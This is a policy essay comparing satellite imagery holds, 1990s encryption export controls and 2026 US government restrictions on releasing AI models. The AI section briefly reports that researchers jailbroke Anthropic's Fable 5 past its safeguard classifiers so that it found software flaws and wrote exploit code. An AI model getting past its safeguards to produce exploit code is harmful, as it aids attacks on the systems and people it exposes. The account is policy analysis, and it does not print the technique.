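- On 4 April it announced an indefinite hold reaching back to about 9 March. This time Planet told customers that the government had asked all satellite imagery companies to withhold pictures of the region, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The email called the request voluntary. Planet would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

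Vantor, the other large American supplier, already had its own controls that let it limit who ordered new pictures or bought old ones of areas where American and allied forces were operating, according to CBS News. The company denied that it was acting on a government request.

In July Planet restored access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. The BBC used them to examine the damage in Iran and found destruction at nearly 800 military sites (Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026)). SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) predicted that researchers would use the archive to study what the armies had done during the blackout. Other restrictions lasted longer. In October the image reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the areas where it could not deliver sharp images had shrunk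 considerably in recent weeks. Over the previous six months, those areas had included a few places in Europe and North America.

Reports of further government pressure appeared in November, but they came from an opinion article in the *New York Times*, and it is not clear that officials had made a new request. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, describes the pressure as new and says the restrictions had spread to Gaza and Lebanon. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarizes the *Times* article as an account of restrictions over much of the year, and adds that Planet had partly restored access by November.

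### Did it protect anyone?

Planet photographs most of the world's land about once a day, more often than any other commercial operator. Without a delay in releasing the pictures, an enemy could use them to find parked aircraft or a new camp, or to check whether its last missile had hit and decide whether to fire another. Planet said it wanted to protect allied personnel and civilians.

Old pictures are much less useful for targeting. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay solved the targeting problem but that he was unsure an indefinite one did. He suspected the real reason for the indefinite delay was embarrassment over what the images had revealed. Bill Greer, who once worked for the company that is now Vantor, also thought the government was mainly restricting what the public could see. Neither had direct evidence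 of officials' motives, and the relevant agencies declined to comment or did not reply. The hold covered damaged American bases. Iran already knew where they were, but hiding the damage could have had a military purpose as well as a political one.

Journalists objected most to losing the first few days. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works with public sources, said that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while governments are still disputing what happened. Some reporters turned to Copernicus, whose images are free but much less detailed, or bought pictures from the French company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. These images helped, but could not replace a daily archive in which reporters might notice something they had not known to look for.

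Iran had other sources of satellite images. It published pictures of more than a hundred strikes on bases and other infrastructure. The *Washington Post* checked them against older Planet images and Copernicus images, and counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. Several news organizations reported that Russia had given Iran targeting data and that China had supplied images. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for providing satellite imagery to Iran. The *Financial Times* reported that one of them had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024.

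Militarnyi reports that Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped covering. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American supplier. The hold may still have been useful, because Iran might otherwise have used such pictures later, and Planet's daily coverage would have been hard to match. But the hold could not deny Iran satellite images in general, and officials have published no evidence of how much it reduced Iran's accuracy.

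### Requests without orders

The 2020 rule may help explain why the government asked instead of issuing an order. An order would not bind Tier 1 satellites, and foreign companies such as Airbus already sell high-resolution images. The government could ask every company at once, whatever its tier.

Companies had commercial reasons to agree. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the US government is the largest customer of several of them, including Planet and Vantor, which both have extensive military and intelligence contracts. Planet's defence and intelligence business grew by more than 50 percent in 2025. A company can consider the risk of losing contracts if it refuses, even if no official threatens it. There is no public evidence of such a threat, and Planet's managers may simply have agreed that the pictures were dangerous.

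A formal order requires a cabinet secretary's decision and, according to CJR's account of the 2020 changes, must cover the smallest area and last for the shortest period necessary. A voluntary request has no such limits and is hard to appeal. Officials have also made informal requests to AI companies, which raise the same difficulty.

Satellite companies had restricted images before 2026. Planet and Vantor, then called Maxar, limited or delayed pictures of Gaza in 2023, and in 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed companies to limit images of its territory. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the main difference in 2026 was that the public knew about the restrictions.

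Congress may replace requests to operators with a legal power. In 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that would let the government stop operators from publishing "sensitive imagery that could harm national security". Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* concluded that this would effectively end the companies' self-regulation. The committee has also asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts. A formal power would make decisions easier to challenge, but it would affect Chinese suppliers no more than requests do.

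### A rule that companies obey and targets avoid

American operators still need a licence, which was the central rule of 1992, but most of the conditions that gave the rule strength are no longer in force. Shutter control is still law for Tiers 2 and 3, but no operator has ever received an order.

Compliance looks strong, because a satellite company can't easily hide from its regulator and needs the licence to stay in business. In April 2026 Planet went beyond its legal duties by restricting imagery of a region that Vantor was already restricting. The smaller American suppliers are harder to judge, because three did not answer CJR's questions and a fourth, BlackSky, declined to comment.

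The third test has different results for 2001 and 2026. In 2001 Ikonos had no commercial rival, so controlling one company kept sharp commercial images of Afghanistan from almost everyone. By 2026 the same approach mostly affected people who relied on American suppliers, including reporters and aid groups, while a hostile government could use its own satellites or turn to its allies. Controls on American companies may still work against an armed group without such allies, or for a new type of sensor that nobody else sells. Tier 3 covers these new sensors, but only for a few years.

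Restrictions can also encourage foreign customers to find suppliers that Washington can't influence. After the United States suspended Ukraine's access to government-purchased images in 2025, Vantor and other companies saw more interest from governments in owning satellites. Planet is helping to meet this demand with a new factory in Berlin, which can expand to build up to 60 satellites a year with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Planet Labs' *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin* (2026) presents the factory as a way for Germany and Europe to gain "sovereign satellite capacity". American licensing depends on who decides what a satellite photographs and where they operate it from, so a European government that buys one of these satellites and runs it from Europe won't need permission from NOAA.

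## Export licences for encryption

The United States used export licences to restrict strong encryption during the Cold War and the 1990s. Encryption software is harder for officials to track than a satellite because it can leave the country as an email attachment. The licences most affected large American software companies, which sold worldwide and could not easily ignore the law.

### How codes became a public subject

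Until the 1970s, the NSA dominated American work on codes. A small commercial market existed, but the most advanced methods were classified, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study ordered by Congress. The government then helped create a civilian market when it adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for its own unclassified data in 1977, and businesses followed. Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper on public-key cryptography drew many university researchers into the field.

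Early attempts to restrain these researchers had little effect. An NSA employee, writing unofficially, warned an engineers' association that a talk by Hellman's group at Stanford could violate export law because foreigners might be in the audience. Stanford consulted its lawyers and the talk went ahead. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but later lifted it. In 1980 the agency offered to take over all government funding of unclassified research on codes, which would have let it review every proposal. The White House decided that the National Science Foundation should keep funding this work alongside the NSA.

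The voluntary review scheme that the NSA settled for came from a group set up at its request by the American Council on Education, an association of universities. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) recounts that the agency had hoped the group would recommend legal limits on publication. The group instead proposed a two-year trial, which began around 1980 and continued beyond the two years. The NSA asked for only a few changes, and the National Research Council found no lasting effect on academic research. The scheme gave the agency early notice of new ideas, but authors who disagreed with it could still publish.

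The government had much more power over products. A company needed government permission to sell encryption abroad, and most large computer companies wanted to sell abroad.

### Encryption as a munition

The State Department put encryption on the U.S. Munitions List, which also covers weapons such as missiles. Until 1983 every export needed its own licence, and the NSA advised on the decisions. A licence named the product and the customer. This suited a sale of radios to a foreign army, but software companies often sold through shops and distributors without knowing the final buyer. Approval could also take weeks or months.

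The Commerce Department had a separate, milder system for dual-use goods. By law it had to decide on licence applications within 120 days and consider whether foreign companies sold the same product, and companies could challenge its decisions before a judge. None of these rules applied to munitions, so the State Department, which licensed them, could refuse a licence even if the customer would then buy the same product from a Swiss company.

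Officials gradually made exceptions. They allowed encryption of any strength in products designed only for banking. They moved authentication products, which verify a user's identity without hiding any data, to the Commerce Department's list. They also usually approved stronger encryption for the foreign offices of American companies.

The most important exception came in 1992, when the NSA and the software industry agreed on quick approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. The software had to use one of two ciphers owned by the American company RSA Data Security. To check a product, the State Department sent its vendor a key and test data, and the vendor had to return the correct encrypted result. The National Research Council found no technical reason for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

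American law never limited the strength of encryption that companies could sell at home. But making, marketing and supporting two versions of a program was expensive, so the export rule weakened domestic products too. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with 128-bit keys in American shops and offered a 40-bit version for download. Most Americans used the 40-bit version because downloading was more convenient. The government knew about this effect and used it to influence which encryption Americans could buy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

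### What a key length means

A key is the secret number that decrypts a message. If a cipher has no weakness, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another until the message makes sense. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. Going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies the work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

The table shows how long trying every key would take at 88 billion keys per second, the speed of a machine that a civil liberties group built in 1998. On average, a search finds the right key about halfway through.

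| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (1992 export limit) | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 435,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

Amateurs could break 40-bit keys well before 1998. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to decrypt a test order sent through Netscape's browser. It took eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with a single $83,000 computer. At that computer's speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years.

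In 1996 the National Research Council recommended that companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily. It expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only very well-funded organizations could sustain a search through its possible keys. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine to carry out this search for less than $250,000. Custom chips connected to an ordinary personal computer did most of the work. According to EFF, the machine broke a DES message in 56 hours, after trying only about a quarter of the keys. The previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers.

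EFF published the machine's design only as a printed book. Posting the same pages online might have been a crime under the export rules.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls with DES. Officials worried that such devices would become popular and make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative called the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with an 80-bit key but let the government decrypt them.

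Each chip had its own built-in key. The government would split a copy of that key into two parts and store them at two federal agencies, an arrangement known as *key escrow*. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both parts, combine them and listen to the call. The plan was meant to give Americans stronger encryption than DES while preserving police access.

The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, although almost all the written comments it received opposed the plan. AT&T put the chip in its device, which few people bought. Diffie and Landau say the programme is generally considered a failure.

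Buyers had good reasons to stay away. Because the cipher was secret, independent experts could not check it for flaws, and it had to come in a chip rather than in cheaper software. Foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone that the US government could listen to. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access while still using the cipher.

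Clipper was also voluntary, so a criminal who feared a wiretap could use something else, and better engineering could not have solved that problem. Making it compulsory would have raised constitutional objections, and the National Research Council thought a ban on other encryption would be largely unenforceable because people could encrypt a message with their own software before giving it to the approved device.

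### Counting the foreign products

Critics of the controls argued that foreigners could already buy strong encryption elsewhere. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, kept a list of products to prove it. By March 1996 the list had 1,181 products from around the world, including the United States. In December 1997 it had 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones.

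*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the count to 805 foreign products from 35 countries. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES, and the study judged foreign and American products to be similar in quality on average. An industry group that opposed the controls paid for part of the study.

The counts show that foreign encryption existed, but they don't measure its quality or how many people used it. The National Research Council noted that Trusted Information Systems had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than 10 percent of the products. The council's committee read some of the brochures and found serious weaknesses in the products, including a British one that accepted single-character keys. But the committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were safer.

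Most of the listed products were also separate security tools, whereas ordinary customers wanted encryption inside their browser, word processor or email program. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. Both sides could therefore be right, because a determined buyer had hundreds of choices while an office that used whatever came with its software got only 40-bit keys.

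The controls gave foreign companies a reason to sell the strong encryption that American companies could not freely export. Brokat, a German company, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software.

*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the count and found 865 products, 546 of them foreign. It also said the 1999 survey had shown that the controls did nothing to reduce availability. That goes further than the evidence, since a count cannot show how many products there would have been without the controls.

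### Source code in court

Free software was the most popular way around the controls. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which used much longer keys than the export rules allowed. It spread abroad over the internet, and a federal grand jury investigated. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's *source code*, the instructions as a programmer writes them, in a book with type that a computer could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book, and prosecutors dropped the case without charging Zimmermann.

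The export rules treated printed code differently from the same code on a website. Two academics argued that this violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one in his favour. The majority considered the licence requirement an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, meaning a rule that stops speech before it happens. One problem was that officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but the President then faced no deadline, as explained by Internet Library, an online collection of legal decisions.

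The ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the court withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then changed the export rules, the rehearing never took place, and the ruling never became binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a textbook chapter containing such code in print, but might need a licence to export it electronically. A district court ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people usually export encryption software to use it rather than to communicate ideas.

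In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. This did not mean that Junger could ignore the export rules, because the judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would directly reduce it. They sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

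The two cases therefore did not settle whether the government may require a licence to publish code, a question that AI models have raised again. *Junger* protected source code as speech but did not rule out regulating it. It also did not decide whether *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, has the same protection.

### From munition to ordinary export

In November 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Many of the licensing staff moved too, so companies doubted that much would change. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop *key recovery*, a new name for key escrow. The government dropped this condition in September 1998, two months after EFF broke DES. By then many customers wanted 128-bit keys, which required almost no extra computing.

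American officials also tried to get other countries to adopt similar rules. In 1998 they persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, to exempt only mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. Each member could still decide how to apply the limit. European governments became less willing to cooperate after learning more about ECHELON, an eavesdropping network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries.

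In 1999 a bill to relax the controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The administration gave in that September, before the full House could vote. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, which was supposed to take no more than 30 days. Sales to foreign governments remained more restricted. That summer the European Union removed most controls on trade among its members and close partners, and in July the United States dropped the licence requirement for exports to the same countries.

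Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the retreat. Online shopping had created a large demand for encryption. Programmers in many countries were writing *open-source* software, which anyone may copy and change, so there was often no single company to hold responsible. The American military also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, and companies had little reason to make it secure if they could not export it.

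### What is left of the rules

The 2000 system has since become looser. In 2010 BIS ended the 30-day wait for less sensitive products. Under the current rules, what an exporter must do depends on the product:

- **Most mass-market products**, such as ordinary phones and apps, need no individual licence. Since March 2021 most have not needed an annual report either, according to Mondaq's *Export Control Reminder*.
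- **Other ordinary products** can leave immediately under a standing permission called License Exception ENC. The company decides for itself which category its product belongs in and reports it to the government once a year, unless BIS has already classified it.
- **More sensitive products** need a classification request to BIS and usually a 30-day wait. BIS's *License Exception ENC* includes in this group equipment for large networks, unpublished source code and products customized for governments. Companies must also report sales of these items twice a year. Some sales to foreign governments still need an individual licence.
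- **Embargoed destinations**, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea, are outside the exception, so exports there generally need a licence.

Published source code is mostly exempt from export licensing, so a person in Tehran can download strong encryption for free, even though an American company may need a licence to sell them a product that contains it. The embargo makes it harder to buy finished equipment and technical support, but it no longer stops people with internet access from getting strong encryption.

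The reports are probably the more useful part of the remaining controls. In 1996 the National Research Council identified two purposes of the controls, to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor the industry. The second purpose survives in the annual reports that companies send to BIS and to an office at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. The government learns who makes which products and, for the sensitive ones, where some of them go. It has not published evidence of how much this helps.

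The rules are still in force, but their main restriction, the limit on encryption strength, is gone. While the limit lasted, large companies generally complied. Netscape and Microsoft shipped 40-bit software even though it hurt their sales. Many researchers and open-source programmers ignored the rules. There were also legal ways to avoid them. For example, an American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which could then add its own.

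### Did the controls buy time?

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that their ability to eavesdrop would inevitably decline, and they wanted to slow that decline. The existence of 805 foreign encryption products does not prove that the policy failed to do so.

The best argument for the controls is that keeping encryption out of popular software could benefit the NSA even if every serious spy already had it. An interception system has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording. If hardly anyone uses encryption, an encrypted message stands out and the system can keep it. Even weak encryption makes sorting much harder if nearly everyone uses it.

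The National Research Council accepted that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and foreign companies had not yet replaced the missing products. In 2001 the Commerce Department still argued that controls "can be very effective" because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, concluded that it had worked for forty of its fifty years.

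It is harder to say how much of that delay the licences caused. For most of those forty years few private buyers wanted encryption, as Inman later acknowledged. Americans could legally use any encryption, yet in 1996 most used none. Americans are an imperfect comparison, though, because the export rules had also weakened the products sold to them.

Encryption spread slowly after 2000, once the licences were gone, which suggests that they had not been the main obstacle. At the start of 2017, about half of the web pages loaded in Firefox were still unencrypted. Cost, inconvenience and lack of interest must have accounted for much of the delay, although software and habits from the 1990s may have prolonged the effect of the controls. The licences probably delayed encryption in mass-market software by several years during the 1990s, and had much less effect before that.

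The delay also did not affect some of the most important targets. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and some foreign targets already used encryption that the United States could not break in practice. The intelligence gains would have come mostly from businesses, individuals and governments without much expertise. Officials have never published enough about what they intercepted to show how valuable those gains were.

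The export controls left security weaknesses that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak keys of the 1990s, because programmers had never removed support for them. Vermeer, who advises caution about using encryption policy as a model for AI, also links export-grade encryption to flaws that researchers found in 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organizations. A product that a company weakens to satisfy a temporary rule can stay in use for decades, and its users may include the government's own police.

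## Government control over the release of AI models

No American law requires a licence to release an AI model. But in June 2026 the government used export controls, which it had once used to restrict encryption, to take two models made by Anthropic off the market for more than two weeks. Foreign customers used the models over the internet without receiving copies, so it was unclear whether the company had exported anything.

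With *hosted access*, a customer sends a request, the model runs on computers the supplier controls, and the customer gets back only the answer. The supplier keeps the *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so a government can much more easily stop people from using it while only one company holds the weights.

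### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about computer security. It required officials to set up two things within 60 days.

The first was a set of classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this decision after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm analysis, points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian regulator. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified tests with the European Union's published criteria. An American developer can't look up the threshold and has to ask the government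 whether its model is covered.

The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who get the model before the public does. The company can work with officials to choose these partners. Some summaries instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* expects companies that take part to get closer cooperation on security, but also more probing questions about their training data and model design. It also warns that hackers may target the federal systems that store the answers.

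The order states that its section on frontier models gives no authority to require a licence to develop or release them. But it leaves intact agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations for defensive work.

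Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, a notice telling one company that a specified transaction now needs an export licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that precedes most new rules. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, frequently as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

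The letter to Anthropic went much further than those. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign person could use Fable or Mythos, whether in Beijing, Toronto or Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The Commerce Department removed the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Mythos had fewer safeguards but returned first because the government could approve its few users by name.

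### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest defence of the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes his account. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He also said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

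Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling a model for this reason would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. The company had never promised perfect safeguards. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to catch the successful ones by monitoring users.

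The company later repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the jailbreak gave foreign hackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and the order had the usual weakness of controls on products that are also available abroad.

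These were Anthropic's own tests, and the government has not published its assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on an official evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this kind of assessment. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the changes the company made in June.

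Officials could reasonably have worried about more than the examples in the report. Anthropic considered Mythos better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. A jailbreak that unlocked all those abilities in Fable would have been serious, and on 12 June officials had known about the problem for at most three days. That justifies an urgent investigation, but it is a weaker reason for cutting off Mythos, whose users were approved defenders who didn't need a jailbreak.

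To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce treated at least some such commitments as a reason to lift the controls, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW.

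### OpenAI's limited release

The government also influenced the release of GPT-5.6, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, without a legal order. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

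OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and the first group would have 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary (Fortune, 2026) but objected to making the process permanent. It argued that the restrictions kept the best tools from, among others, people who defend computer systems (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

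The government had cleared a wide release by 8 July, after CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The restriction lasted about 12 days, compared with 18 for the controls on Anthropic.

It is hard to know how free OpenAI was to refuse. Like the satellite companies that withheld images of the Gulf that spring, it received a request, not an order. But the request came two weeks after Commerce had shown what it could do to a competitor. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route, according to S&P Global (2026). A company can still decline to take part, but it has to consider that it might receive an is-informed letter.

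### A framework nobody can read

The White House said it finished the voluntary framework on 1 August, but it has not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the text, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the scheme, and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says the framework applies to models whose developers don't release their code to the public. Officials have otherwise described it only in general terms.

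On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Its list of them gives a few clues, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages long, is the only record that the government identified as covering the scheme's legal basis.
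- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming partners who could use a covered model before its release. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were still approving individual customers well after the disputes of June had ended.

The government argues that releasing the records could gravely damage national security and that the lists of partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. The second argument justifies removing the customers' names, but not preventing companies outside the scheme from learning what it requires. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy helps large companies because they have seen the rules and most developers of open-source models have not.

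Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. That fairly describes how GPT-5.6 reached the market, because customers needed official approval. Whether it holds more generally is harder to test, because nobody outside the scheme knows what happens when a company declines to join or when officials and a developer disagree about a release date.

### Is using a model an export?

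Suppose an engineer in Toronto gives Fable a program and asks it to look for security flaws. The model runs in the United States and sends back a list. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might try to control:

- **The weights** are the easiest to treat as technology under export law, but they never left Anthropic's computers. A licence requirement for the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them. It wouldn't affect the engineer.
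- **The answer** did cross the border. Export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use certain goods and software, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Most of what Fable writes would not.
- **Use of the model** is what the letter restricted, and it has the weakest legal support.

Commerce had taken the opposite view for years. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if the supplier transferred no source code or technology. The opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm considers it equally new for Commerce to treat a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.

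For foreigners inside the United States, the government has to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal something about the technology and that potential access is not enough. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore argues that the government's reading stretches the rule considerably.

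Commerce's best counterargument is based on *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way. If answers can transfer much of a model's ability, the supplier may have released the technology without sending the weights. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is good but not decisive, since distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing a large program.

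The two legal provisions in the letter raise further problems. One lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some basis for that concern, but knows of no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is broader, but Commerce still has to show that the activity it restricts is an export.

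Congress has considered giving Commerce clearer authority. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet, but the bill had not become law by the end of June. Opponents of the letter argue that Congress would not need the bill if Commerce already had the power. Courts are often cautious about such arguments, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

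One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable. It claimed that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. This claim was important because export law exempts these decisions from much of the courts' usual review of government agencies. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers.

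As a result, no court has decided whether hosted access is an export. Commerce has not given up its claim either. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited the risks the models "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, but did not concede that the letter had been unlawful.

### The planned control on weights

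The government had already published a rule on model weights and then abandoned it. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It dealt mostly with chips, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Department's export list, under the classification ECCN 4E091. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. Weights that a developer had published for anyone to download were exempt.

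In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Officials said the rule would have stifled innovation. More than a year later, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) still described the classification as unenforced, while the Harvard essay treats it as repealed. Either way, exporters have no working rule for which weights need a licence.

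The classification would not have solved the problem of June 2026, because it covered copies of the weights, not use of the model. But it would have given Commerce a public definition of a controlled model, which the is-informed letter lacked.

### Weights and free speech

Requiring a licence to publish model weights could also conflict with the First Amendment. In earlier cases about encryption, the judges in *Junger* accepted that source code is speech, and the court in *Bernstein* went further but later withdrew its ruling. Someone who wants to publish weights can argue that weights are also information that researchers study, modify and share, and that a licence requirement is therefore a prior restraint.

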